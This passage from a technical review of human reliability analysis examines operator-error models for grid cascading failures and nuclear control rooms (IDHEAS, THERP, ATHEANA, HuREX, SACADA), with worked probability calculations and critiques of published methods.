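The cascade can reach level 3 by accumulating failures or by losing one large line. Wang and colleagues assume that lines fail at random from among those still working, so the chance of jumping a level depends on how many large lines remain. In Ohio the order was less random, because each loss pushed more power onto particular neighbouring lines.

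### The effect on blackout size

Wang and colleagues describe the grid by its loading level (total demand as a share of generating capacity), how far below its nominal capacity a line may trip, and the share of load that operators cannot shed. They start each cascade with two failed lines and calculate the probability of each possible number of failed lines at the end.

The paper's main result is for a grid at 75 percent loading, where lines may trip at 30 percent below capacity and operators cannot shed 30 percent of the load. With perfect operators, the probability of a blackout falls exponentially with its size, so very large ones are extremely rare. With operator error included, the distribution has what the paper calls a power-law tail. Under a power law, doubling the size of a blackout always divides its probability by the same number, and the largest blackouts remain a serious possibility.

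Operators make the most difference on a grid that is fairly stressed but not yet critical. At 90 percent loading, with the other two settings unchanged, the tail of the distribution is a power law even with perfect operators. When lines trip only 10 percent below capacity and operators can shed nearly all load, the distribution stays roughly exponential at every loading level tested, even when operators make errors. The researchers also found that a grid can compensate for operator error by making more of its load available for shedding.

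The size of the effect can be calculated from the published formulas. At the 75 percent setting, the basic chance that the cascade stops is about 12 percent when two lines are down. It falls to 6 percent by the ninth line and stays there until more than a hundred have failed. With perfect operators, a cascade that has reached 11 lines has an 8 percent chance of growing beyond 50. With the diagnosis value, g is 0.25 at this stage, so the stopping chance drops to 1.5 percent per line and the chance of passing 50 lines rises to 55 percent. With the action value, the chance of passing 50 lines rises only to 10 percent.

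The main result therefore holds only with a value close to the diagnosis value. Wang and colleagues explain that the choice depends on whether the scenario involves diagnosis or action, but they do not state which value they used for their graphs. The diagnosis value is easier to defend for a cascade, since FirstEnergy's operators did not understand what was happening for most of the afternoon. A fault model whose conclusion depends this much on one choice should still report the results for both values.

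The term "power law" may also be inaccurate here. A constant chance of stopping produces an exponential distribution, and these formulas make that chance constant between 11 and 50 lines. Operator error makes the curve much flatter, and on a network of 186 lines a flat exponential can look like a power law. The practical warning about large blackouts still holds, but the tail's shape is weak evidence about its cause. Wang and colleagues note that Carreras and colleagues found a power-law tail in 15 years of North American blackout records, but the model produces a similar tail from high loading alone.

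### How much rests on chosen numbers

Historical cases and interviews with operators informed the model, but no data determine the value of b. Wang and colleagues set b to 10, 2.5, 1.5 and 0 because they reasoned that errors do the most damage early in a cascade and none at the end. With the diagnosis value at level 3, setting b to 1 instead of 1.5 lowers the chance that the cascade passes 50 lines from 55 percent to 30 percent. Setting b to 2 raises the chance to 100 percent, because g is then zero.

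The chosen values also don't match the reasoning behind them. At level 1, b is at its highest, but the HEP is so low that error reduces the stopping chance by only 1 percent, compared with 75 percent at level 3. Early errors are therefore almost harmless in the model, whereas in Ohio the operators could have done most early on and did nothing.

At level 4, Wang and colleagues set b to zero because operators can no longer influence the outcome. But the basic stopping chance already assumes that operators respond correctly, so the resulting g of 1 treats them as performing perfectly when they have no time to act. With the diagnosis value, the chance that the cascade stops jumps from 1.5 percent back to 6 percent when the fifty-first line fails. A more consistent version would take the basic chance for this level from simulations with no operator action.

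Two discrepancies in the paper matter less. Its table gives high stress for level 2, while its text gives nominal stress in one sentence and higher stress than at level 1 in another. With the diagnosis value, nominal stress would halve the HEP to 0.01 and raise g from 0.95 to 0.975. The paper's formula for three or more factors also omits the subtraction in the SPAR-H manual's denominator, leaving N × M + 1. This changes the probability by less than 1 percent of its value, and the results use only two factors.

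A more serious limitation is that the model's stress and time factors depend on the true state of the grid, but operators are affected by the state they believe it is in. The second line that FirstEnergy lost had been carrying more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes, which would put the crew at level 3 by the thresholds in the table, although those were made for a different network. The operators did not know that the line was lost, so its loss could not have put them under extreme stress. The SPAR-H factor for displays would have raised their error probability from 14:14 onwards, before any of the three lines tripped, but it is one of the six factors that the model omits.

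Finally, an operator's error in this model can only let the cascade continue. No operator disconnects the wrong line, and no correct action has a harmful side effect, so the model cannot represent the measures that raised Spain's voltage. It also cannot represent the voltage cascade itself, because it counts only line failures. Wang and colleagues suggest adding generator failures as a variable. That would help, but the model would also have to include the voltage that makes the generators disconnect.

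### Errors that vary with the grid, and actions that backfire

Some of the same researchers replaced the four levels with a continuous relationship. In *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids*, Shuvro, Das and colleagues (2019) made the HEP depend on the condition of the grid and on the operators' training and experience. They matched three shaping factors to the number of failed lines by histogram equalization, which roughly pairs the two by rank. For example, the model assigns the worst tenth of the operator conditions found in experiments to the worst tenth of grid states.

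This gives the factors a basis in experimental data, which Wang and colleagues' b lacks. It also lets the researchers look for combinations of factors that are both common and dangerous, which are more useful to a training manager than the worst possible combination. The pairing works only if the HEP never falls as more lines fail. FirstEnergy's operators are a counterexample, at least for diagnosis. They understood least when one line was down, and began to grasp their situation after three had failed and the telephone calls had accumulated.

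Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux (2024), at the Université libre de Bruxelles, try to represent operators' actions directly. They find the correct action after each set of failures using optimal power flow, a calculation of the best feasible adjustment of generation and load. They then use human reliability analysis to estimate the chance that operators do not carry out that action. They compare the expected loss of supply on two standard test networks when operators do nothing, act perfectly, and act imperfectly. This design is useful for a fault model because the first two cases bound the benefit a designer can expect from operators, provided their actions are never worse than doing nothing.

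The same researchers point out that operators who are stressed and short of time may take counter-productive actions, which are worse than doing nothing. In a second paper, Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) extend the method to cover more ways for operators to fail and a wider range of consequences, and they separate failures of diagnosis from failures of action. They also test how much the results depend on the choice of nominal failure probability, which Wang and colleagues' result depends on.

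The separation fits the events in Ohio. Until 15:42 the operators had the wrong picture of the grid, so a better ability to shed load would not have helped. After 15:45 they knew they were in trouble, but the lack of remote switches and practised emergency routines held them back. A single HEP for "operators fail to shed load" covers both periods, so an analyst can't use it to choose between remedies. Two categories are still coarse, and nuclear analysts now use methods that divide diagnosis into its mental steps. Other grid researchers treat the operator as a strategist who anticipates what happens next.

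### Response time

All of these models represent shortage of time through a multiplier or a failure probability. Bessani and colleagues instead simulated the time operators take to respond, in a 2016 study of power distribution networks, the local grids that serve customers directly. Their simulation runs a network through many random histories. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, response time affects the reliability measures that concern how long failures last. One would expect this if a fault has already cut customers off and a slow operator only prolongs the outage. On a transmission grid, a slow response can also turn a small failure into a large one.

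In *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, an earlier paper by Anghel, Werley and Motter of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Northwestern University, the operator must relieve an overloaded line before it heats up enough to sag and trip. Response times are random, and the operator is boundedly rational. The response may be poor because monitoring equipment has failed or because the operator misjudges how serious the overload is, both of which happened in Ohio. The researchers did not calibrate their line failure rate to utilities' records. Their simplified power-flow equations also leave out voltage, so the model could not reproduce the Iberian collapse.

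If the line starts at temperature T₀, trips at T_c, and would eventually reach T_e under its new load, their heating equation gives the time available as

t = τ × ln[(T_e − T₀) / (T_e − T_c)],

where τ measures how slowly the line heats. (The published formula has the fraction upside down, which would make the time negative.) Take a hypothetical line at 60°C that trips at 100°C, with a τ of ten minutes. If its new load would bring it to 110°C, the operator has about 16 minutes. If the load would bring it to 140°C, the operator has 7.

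The error probability is then the chance that the response takes longer than the time available. Suppose response times average ten minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few take very long. The operator would miss the 16-minute deadline 20 percent of the time and the 7-minute deadline 50 percent of the time. If the operator had only the 24 seconds between the Granada trip and Spain's separation from its neighbours, the error probability would be 96 percent.

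## Nuclear control rooms: breaking an action into its mental steps

In grid models based on response time, operators fail only by being too slow. A crew can also act in time but do the wrong thing, or never notice that it needs to act. Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of running out of time separately from the probability of these other errors, then combine the two. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes the current US method.

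One of its worked examples is an emergency action operators call feed and bleed. A pressurised-water reactor normally sheds heat through steam generators, which boil water from the feedwater pumps. If the main and auxiliary pumps both fail, the steam generators boil dry. As a last resort, the crew pumps cold water into the reactor's own cooling circuit and opens relief valves to let hot water and steam out. The valves sit on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure.

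The cue to start is low water level in three steam generators or high pressure in the circuit. The crew then has about 20 minutes to prevent core damage. They have to stop the reactor coolant pumps, start the injection pumps, check a series of valves, and open the relief valves from the control room.

### Five functions and their failures

The NRC divides a crew's work into five functions. Detection means noticing cues or gathering information, and understanding means fitting that information into a picture of what the plant is doing. Decision-making means choosing a response, and action execution means carrying it out. The fifth, coordination between teams, covers interaction between groups such as the control room crew and operators out in the plant. Communication within the control room crew counts as part of the other four.

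Each function's only failure mode is that the crew does not accomplish it. The analyst estimates each failure assuming that the earlier functions succeeded, so a failure of understanding means that the crew read the instruments correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. The table shows the NRC's ratings for feed and bleed, with an illustration of each failure.

| Function | How it could fail | Analyst's rating | Probability |
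|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The crew misses the falling water level | A few competing signals | 0.003 |
| Understanding | The crew sees the level but does not realise that the steam generators can no longer cool the reactor | Straightforward diagnosis | 0.001 |
| Decision-making | The crew understands the problem but does not start feed and bleed | Simple choice, emotional stress (× 1.2) | 0.0012 |
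| Action execution | An operator skips a step or turns the wrong switch | Many steps, time pressure (× 3) | 0.003 |
| Coordination between teams | Not applicable | Only the control room crew takes part | Omitted |

The action succeeds only if all four functions do. The probability of a cognitive failure, Pc, is therefore 1 − (0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9988 × 0.997), or about 0.0082.

### How conditions change the probabilities

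The ratings come from 20 performance-influencing factors. Three of them set the base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. If none of the three causes difficulty, the analyst uses a minimum of 0.0001 for detection and execution and 0.001 for the other functions. Difficult conditions raise these figures steeply. For example, the base probability of misunderstanding is 0.1 in an unfamiliar scenario and 0.3 when key information is misleading.

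The other 17 factors have weights, which the analyst applies to the base probability:

P(failure mode) = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R.

R accounts for the chance that the crew notices and corrects its mistake. It is 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher number, and the NRC suggests no values. Because the weights are added, factors of 3 and 5 together raise the probability sevenfold, compared with fifteenfold in SPAR-H, where factors multiply. The NRC acknowledges that a sum may not be a good estimate when factors interact.

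Dividing the action into functions lets an analyst weight the same condition differently for each one. A procedure that does not match the situation multiplies failures of understanding and decision-making by 17, but failures of detection and execution by only 1.1. Poor supervision mainly affects detection and execution, with a multiplier of 10, compared with 1.1 for understanding and decision-making. The analyst can use these differences to choose between remedies.

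Some of the weights are placeholders. Understaffing, for example, has a weight of 1.1 for every function, because the NRC had evidence that it does harm but no error rates to show how much. An analyst who relies on that weight will always find that understaffing has little effect.

The result for feed and bleed also depends heavily on the assumption that the crew does not hesitate. Feed and bleed spills radioactive coolant inside the containment building, so a crew that expects to get a feedwater pump running again has a reason to wait. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all feedwater. The procedure called for feed and bleed, but the shift supervisor held off while other operators restarted the auxiliary pumps.

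The NRC's worksheet suggests rating such reluctance as a conflict between goals, which has a base probability of 0.14. The weight for stress raises the probability of a decision-making failure to 0.168, so the total rises from 0.0082 to about 0.17. No other rating in the example changes the total nearly as much. For instance, if the analyst counts the procedure as having "a few" steps instead of "many", the total falls only from 0.0082 to 0.0055.

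SPAR-H gives 0.02 for the same action, and ten estimates from industry studies have a geometric mean of 0.013. The agreement with SPAR-H is weaker support than it looks, because the SPAR-H analysts considered the need for action obvious and left out diagnosis.

### Running out of time

The other part of the calculation is Pt, the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. The analyst assumes a normal working pace here and counts the effect of time pressure on errors under Pc. The overall probability of failure is

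P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc).

Suppose the time an action takes is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the crew has 30 minutes. The deadline is two standard deviations above the mean, so Pt is about 0.023. If Pc is 0.01, P is 1 − 0.977 × 0.99, or about 0.033.

Multiplying the two chances of success assumes that slowness and error are independent. If slow crews are also more likely to make mistakes, the two failures overlap and the total chance of failure falls towards 0.023, so the formula overestimates the risk.

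Treating the available time as exactly 30 minutes is more dangerous. The time available depends on how fast the plant deteriorates, which varies too. If it also has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, Pt rises from 0.023 to 0.079. The NRC warns that using a fixed time underestimates Pt, and gives the example of an action with a median duration of 20 minutes. With exactly 30 minutes available, Pt is 0.00013. If the available time varies around a median of 30 minutes, Pt is 0.0029 or 0.025, depending on which of two standard curves the analyst chooses. The curves have the same median and 95th percentile but differ in how often the time is very short. Analysts rarely have the data to choose between them.

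For feed and bleed, the NRC estimates that crews need 8 to 11 minutes and have 18 to 22, which gives a Pt of 0.00005. Other curves raise it to as much as 0.0035. Hesitation would also matter here, because a crew that waits ten minutes for a feedwater pump has about ten left for work that takes seven to nine.

### Dependence between successive actions

An accident usually gives operators several chances to intervene, so the analyst must also account for dependence between their failures. The standard equations come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published in 1983. The analyst chooses one of THERP's five levels of dependence by judging how closely two actions are linked, for example because the same people perform them in quick succession. In the table, N is the second action's basic HEP, and the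 last column assumes that the first action also has an HEP of 0.01.

| Dependence | HEP of the second action after a first failure | If N = 0.01 | Both actions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The equations are easier to interpret as mixtures. Under low dependence, the first failure carries over to the second action 1 time in 20, and otherwise the second action fails at its usual rate. If that rate is 0.01, the second action's failure probability after a first failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. The first failure carries over 1 time in 7 under moderate dependence and 1 time in 2 under high dependence.

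The dependence level therefore matters far more than the basic HEP. Reducing N a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, lowers the low-dependence result only from 0.06 to 0.05, so an analyst's time is better spent choosing the level than refining N. The equations also don't explain why one failure should make the next more likely, so they are little help in preventing it.

### Asking what the first failure changes

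The NRC's newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), requires a reason for treating two actions as dependent. The analyst checks whether the actions involve the same function or system, the same people, the same place or the same procedure, and whether they come close together in time. If none of these links exists, the actions are independent. If both rely on the same faulty procedure and the crew has no chance to recover, dependence is complete.

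In other cases the analyst works out how the first failure would change the conditions for the second action. Each change that the analyst cannot rule out gets a value d, and the HEP becomes

1 − (1 − N)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)….

With a single d of 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2, this is the THERP equation for low, moderate or high dependence. Unlike in THERP, each d belongs to a specific mechanism. If the first failure distorts the crew's picture of the plant, d is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on severity, and a basic HEP of 0.01 rises to 0.06, 0.11 or 0.31. A distraction in the same room has a d of 0.002, far below THERP's lowest nonzero level.

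Suppose a crew has failed to restart the auxiliary feedwater pumps and now needs feed and bleed. Kichline and colleagues allow the analyst to rule out unfamiliarity, because crews train to use feed and bleed after other steps have failed. The crew has 20 minutes for about 9.5 minutes of work, and time pressure adds a d of 0.01. A bias towards expecting the pumps to return, if the crew has one, adds another 0.05. With both, the HEP rises from 0.0082 to 0.067, close to THERP's 0.058 for low dependence, but the analyst can now see that most of the increase comes from the crew's expectation, which training could address.

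These values are for screening, and an analyst who lacks the information to choose a severity has to use the highest. A more detailed analysis changes the influencing factors themselves and recalculates the HEP with IDHEAS-ECA.

### One cause behind a group of failures

Checking actions in pairs is laborious because a full plant model can contain tens of thousands of combinations of human failures, and analysts normally find them only after finishing the rest of the model. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, published an alternative in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*. Analysts group actions that serve the same safety function or support system, write a short account of what could make the crew fail at all of them, and add one event for that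 shared cause to the fault tree. An OR gate joins this event to each action in the group, as it would join a shared cause of pump failures to each pump.

If the actions' cognitive failure probabilities are similar, usually within a factor of ten, the analyst can use the lowest as the shared event's probability. Otherwise the analyst assesses the shared cause from scratch. When every familiar mechanism is negligible, the crew could still fail by concentrating on the wrong problem. EPRI recommends a probability of 0.0005 for this if the crew has less than an hour to recover and 0.00005 if it has longer.

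In EPRI's example, seven actions protect the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, with time limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Their cognitive failure probabilities range from 0.00014 to 0.027. The lowest-value rule gives 0.00014, and the assessment from scratch gives 0.0005. The range is too wide for the lowest-value rule, but Thornsbury and colleagues leave the choice between the two figures to a later check against plant experience. They mention a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant during which seal cooling was neglected, which seems a good reason to prefer 0.0005.

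The choice of method matters most when operators have several chances to act. For three actions with an HEP of 0.01 each, low THERP dependence between successive actions gives a probability of 0.000035 that all three fail. If the model instead includes a shared cause with a probability of 0.0005, the total stays at about 0.0005 however many actions the designer adds. The shared-cause model is more realistic for a crew working on the wrong problem, because the crew will miss the third opportunity for the same reason as the first.

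The 0.0005 figure has a thin basis. EPRI started from 0.00001, raised it to 0.00005 because of the uncertainty, and multiplied that by ten for short emergencies, in which extra staff may not arrive in time. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

### Treating the first action as evidence

A first failure can also reveal conditions that were already there. If a crew garbles a message, its members may be stressed or working badly together, and either problem would affect the next task too. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026), presented in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a probabilistic safety assessment conference, offers a way to calculate this effect. It uses a Bayesian network, which links variables by conditional probabilities so that evidence about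 one changes the estimates for the others.

They built the network into Phoenix, an HRA method that Mosleh helped develop. A Phoenix analyst draws a tree of the critical tasks in a scenario, then uses fault trees to break each task's failure into failures to gather information, decide or act. A Bayesian network connects these failures to the factors that influence them.

In the case study, a plant has lost all alternating-current power, and three operators leave the control room to open the main steam relief valves by hand. Their first task is to follow the right procedure, and their second is to operate the right valve. Stress and team effectiveness affect both. Before the operators start, the probability that stress is degrading their performance is 0.333, and the probability of poor teamwork is 0.438. After the operators communicate successfully during the first task, Cheng and colleagues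 lower these probabilities to 0.323 and 0.430. The probability of operating the wrong valve then falls from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468.

A 2 percent reduction makes no practical difference, and the paper overstates it. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of successful communication, which is 0.987 on the published figures, but the paper divides by 1. The correct values are 0.327 for stress and 0.436 for teamwork. Observing successful communication hardly changes the estimates because even a stressed crew with poor teamwork communicates successfully 96 percent of the time.

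Failure in the first task would be much stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues do not calculate that case, because the operators in their scenario reach the valves only if that task succeeds. Based on the same published figures, failed communication would raise the probability of degrading stress to 0.79 and of poor teamwork to 0.60. The probability of operating the wrong valve could then rise at most 2.75-fold, to about 0.0013. THERP's low-dependence level would put it at 0.05, about 40 times higher.

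This gap arises partly because the example covers only conditions that both tasks share from the start. The full method also allows a first failure to create stress or use up time, but Cheng and colleagues leave demonstrating this to another paper. Until they publish it, the network's main advantage is that a reader can trace each step of the calculation and find errors like the missing division.

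### Wrong actions that seem right

All of these calculations start from a list of actions that operators ought to take, which makes errors of commission, or wrong actions, hard to include. In a control room with 500 switches, an operator could wrongly use any one of them, or any of about 125,000 pairs, at any point in the accident. Whether an action is an error also depends on the situation. Opening the pressurizer's relief valves saves the reactor when feedwater has failed, but at another time it creates a leak. A wrong action can also lead to a sequence of events that the analyst's event tree does not include.

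The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows how such an error can happen. A relief valve on the pressurizer stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it. A panel light suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. The water level in the pressurizer was high, and operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically. Part of the core melted. Kichline and colleagues use the accident as an example of a crew sharing the same mistaken understanding, because the operators did not think the reactor needed water.

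The NRC developed ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) to find situations of this kind, and published its main guide in 2000. The method's premise is that when people take wrong actions in serious accidents, it is mostly because the state of the plant, together with their training, procedures and displays, makes those actions look right. ATHEANA's term for such a combination is an "error-forcing context".

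The analysts narrow the search by working backward. They choose a safety function, such as keeping the core covered with water, and list the ways operators could defeat it, such as stopping a pump that should be running. Next they describe how crews are trained to expect the accident to unfold. They then look for departures from it, such as a failed instrument or an unusually slow leak, where following a familiar rule would lead the crew to take one of the listed actions. Finally, they consider what might alert the crew to the mistake in time.

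The probability of the error is the sum, over all the contexts found, of

P(context) × P(wrong action in that context) × P(no recovery).

Suppose a misleading context arises in 1 accident in 100, and half of all crews then stop the pump and do not recover. In the other 99 accidents, crews make this error 1 time in 2,000. The total probability of the error is about 0.005 + 0.0005, or 0.0055 per accident, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the misleading context. Better training for ordinary accidents would barely reduce the total, whereas an instrument that showed the valve's true position might remove most of it.

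Analysts using ATHEANA, like those using STPA, look for reasons why a harmful action would make sense to the person taking it, but they also estimate the action's probability. They usually rely on expert judgement for this, because misleading contexts are too rare and varied for anyone to have counted the errors made in them. Finding these contexts requires a team that knows the plant, its procedures and its crews well, and even that team may fail to imagine some of them. IDHEAS-ECA analysts are told to consider that a crew may mistakenly switch off an automatic system, believing this will help. But they normally take their list of human failure events from the existing plant model, so they will usually miss any error of commission that the model omits.

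## What simulator studies show about errors under stress

Ordinary operator errors happen often enough to count, unlike the misleading situations that ATHEANA analysts look for. Nuclear crews train regularly in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room and the plant's behaviour. Researchers in South Korea and the United States have used these sessions to measure error rates. The results are good evidence of how often trained crews misread an instrument or turn the wrong switch. They are weaker evidence of the effects of stress, because a simulator can create a heavy workload and time pressure but not real danger.

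### Korean training records

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction), a system for obtaining error rates from video recordings and simulator logs. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) uses HuREX records of 165 training sessions from 2017 to 2019. Crews in digital control rooms for the APR-1400, a Korean pressurised-water reactor, faced 20 scenarios, ranging from a leak of turbine fluid to a loss of all feedwater.

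HuREX analysts break the crew's work into 22 types of small task, such as checking whether a valve is closed, moving to another procedure or starting a pump. Each time a crew has to perform one of these tasks, it has one opportunity for error. Analysts count a departure from the procedure as an error only if it could harm the safety of the plant, directly or indirectly.

Crews made 27 errors in 22,792 opportunities (about 1 in 840) when gathering information, and 77 errors in 3,771 opportunities (about 1 in 50) when carrying out actions. The error rate was highest for actions that needed continual adjustment, such as cooling the reactor with bypass valves, where crews made 29 errors in 556 opportunities (about 1 in 19).

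The sessions contain much less evidence about misunderstanding. Crews had to interpret the state of the plant only 213 times and made one error. Twelve of those tasks were fault diagnoses, and crews got them all right. HuREX therefore covers reading and switching far better than the failures of understanding that mattered most in Ohio and at Three Mile Island.

The records also show which errors crews corrected. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method includes no suggested values for corrections. Crews in the digital rooms corrected 15 of their 27 information errors but only 10 of their 77 action errors. Crews in older analogue rooms corrected 9 of 20 action errors, though 20 is a small sample for comparison. Park and colleagues suspect that finding the right screen adds work in a digital room.

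### From counts to a method

The Korean institute built its own HRA method on HuREX and named it EMBRACE (Empirical data-Based crew Reliability Assessment and Cognitive Error analysis). Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, describe the current version. The analyst adds the probability that the crew runs out of time to the probability that it makes an error in following the procedure. The first of these is

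P(too slow) = 1 − Φ[ln(Tₐ / Tᵣ) / 0.3403],

where Tₐ is the time available, Tᵣ is the time a crew typically needs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant 0.3403 comes from the spread of response times in HuREX.

This spread is wide. If a crew typically needs 20 minutes and has 30, the formula gives a 0.12 probability that it runs out of time. The NRC's example with the same two times gave 0.00013, because it assumed much less variation. An analyst who guesses at the variation between crews can therefore misestimate this probability by a factor of several hundred, even with the right average.

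To estimate the second probability, the analyst lists the critical tasks and multiplies the base error probability of each by weights for adverse conditions. The analyst then adds the results and multiplies the total by the chance that nobody corrects the error. The base probability is 0.00011 for checking an indicator, 0.0018 for a simple switch and 0.015 for continual adjustment. Park and colleagues report rates of 0.0020, 0.013 and 0.052 for the same tasks in the training sessions. Kim and colleagues describe the base values as idealised, so an analyst who applies no weights is assuming a crew that performs several times better than the average crew in training.

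EMBRACE also replaces THERP's five levels of dependence with a formula. One term adds 0.5 to the second action's failure probability if the same crew has to respond to the same alarm or indicator for both actions and has no time to recheck. If nothing else links the actions, a basic HEP of 0.01 becomes 0.51, almost exactly THERP's result for high dependence. The 0.5 is a default penalty, so this part of the method lacks the empirical basis of the task error rates.

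### Grades from American instructors

The NRC's SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) database gets most of its data from plant instructors. One US plant has used it in routine training since 2012. Instructors divide each scenario into training objectives, such as manually tripping the emergency diesel generators after they lose cooling water and before they trip automatically. Each crew's attempt at an objective counts as one opportunity for error, and an "unsatisfactory" grade is the closest equivalent to an error.

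*Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione, 2016) reports that crews received 89 unsatisfactory grades in 7,042 opportunities recorded by April 2015, a rate of 1.3 percent. The rate was 0.7 percent for objectives that mainly involved detection, 0.9 percent for decisions, 1.6 percent for understanding and 1.8 percent for actions. These rates are not directly comparable with HuREX's, because one training objective can include several of HuREX's small tasks.

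Instructors also apply a stricter standard than a fault model does. One crew was slow to start the procedure for inadequate core cooling because it was already working through several others. The supervisor noticed, and the delay did not affect control of the plant, but the instructors still graded it unsatisfactory. HRA normally counts a failure only if the plant loses a function. In another exercise, an operator left pumps drawing from a water tank as it ran low, expecting the level to stop falling, and nobody corrected the mistake. That error was also graded unsatisfactory, but it does belong in a fault model.

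*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) uses both databases to estimate the probability that a crew fails at feed and bleed, the last-resort method of cooling a reactor. Three analyses of SACADA data gave 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061, and HuREX data gave 0.039. All four estimates are higher than the 0.0082 in the NRC's worked example, though the plants and assumed scenarios differ.

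The totals agree better than their components. For the decision to start feed and bleed, an analysis that used only records with exactly matching conditions gave 0.053, while one that also included similar conditions gave 0.0034, a sixteenth as much. SACADA had about 18,000 observations at the time, but its conditions can combine in at least 60,000 ways for each mental function, so exact matches are scarce and analysts have to judge which conditions are similar enough. The HuREX estimate also relied on judgement, because Kim and colleagues halved it to account for a later step in the procedure that gives the crew a chance to notice its error. They had no data on how often crews notice, so they took the factor of 0.5 from THERP's rules.

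HuREX has only ten sessions of feed and bleed, too few to estimate the failure rate simply by counting the crews that fail. Even ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent.

### No errors in 200 opportunities

SACADA contains a larger example of the same problem. Chang and colleagues selected decisions that followed a procedure, in a familiar situation with clear criteria and normal time, but with extensive communication and one crew member working without a backup. They found 201 opportunities for such decisions, and none received an unsatisfactory grade. The true error rate is presumably not zero, so an analyst needs a way to estimate it.

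If the rate is p and the opportunities are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 opportunities, the bound is about 0.015. Dividing 3 by the number of opportunities gives a good approximation. If crews failed 1.5 percent of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in 200 opportunities.

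An upper bound is a poor best estimate, and analysts often use the Jeffreys estimate instead. This is a Bayesian method that starts from a weak assumption about the rate, equivalent to having already seen half an error and half a success. With k errors in n opportunities, the estimate is

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

For no errors in 200, this gives 0.5/201, or about 0.0025. The same starting assumption gives an upper 95 percent bound of 0.0096. This bound is lower than 0.015 because the assumption gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1, and the absence of errors rules out those close to 1. An analyst should state the starting assumption because it affects the result when data are this sparse.

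A record of 200 opportunities without an error cannot distinguish a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01 from one of 0.0001. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 error-free opportunities. Chang and colleagues mention that each reactor has five or six crews. If each of six crews had one opportunity per exercise, reaching 3,000 would take 500 exercises. Supporting the NRC's minimum HEP of 0.0001 for detection would take 5,000 exercises.

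Even these figures are optimistic, because the opportunities are not fully independent. The 201 decisions came from 16 tasks in nine scenarios, and the same crews appear repeatedly. If a crew nearly always gets a certain task right, watching it succeed again adds little information.

Small numbers also make comparisons between conditions unreliable. When Chang and colleagues changed one condition, so that crews had to decide from their own knowledge instead of following a procedure, they found one unsatisfactory grade in 115 opportunities. If the two kinds of decision were equally error-prone, a single failure among the 316 opportunities would still fall in the knowledge-based group 36 percent of the time.

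### Students in place of operators

Licensed operators are scarce and expensive, so researchers have tried to get larger samples by using students. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at the NRC's facility trained students at the University of Central Florida to play reactor operators on a simplified control panel. The students checked instruments, watched for changes in readings, and operated controls. The researchers left out tasks that required knowledge of the plant.

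These experiments mainly studied workload, which the researchers measured with questionnaires and recordings of brain and heart activity, as well as task performance. Watching for changes was the hardest task in every session and produced the highest workload. The error rate in such a task is the share of changes that the operator misses. Hughes and colleagues also found that workload and performance could diverge, so a designer cannot infer an error rate from how hard operators say they are working.

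Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, extended the research to formerly licensed operators, using analogue and digital simulators. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* later compared three of the facility's studies, including one with 71 students and another with 18 experts. It concluded that the simplified tasks placed similar mental demands on both groups, and that students can help identify workload-related safety concerns.

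Similar demands do not guarantee similar error rates, however. Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) tested this with 36 students and 36 licensed operators in South Korea, all working alone rather than in crews. The programme used Rancor, a highly simplified simulated plant with a few screens of controls, and the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), a more complicated model of a real reactor type. Park and colleagues counted opportunities and errors by HuREX's task types, so the table can also include Korean crews in full-scope simulators.

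| Task | Rancor, students | Rancor, operators | CNS, students | CNS, operators | Full-scope, crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
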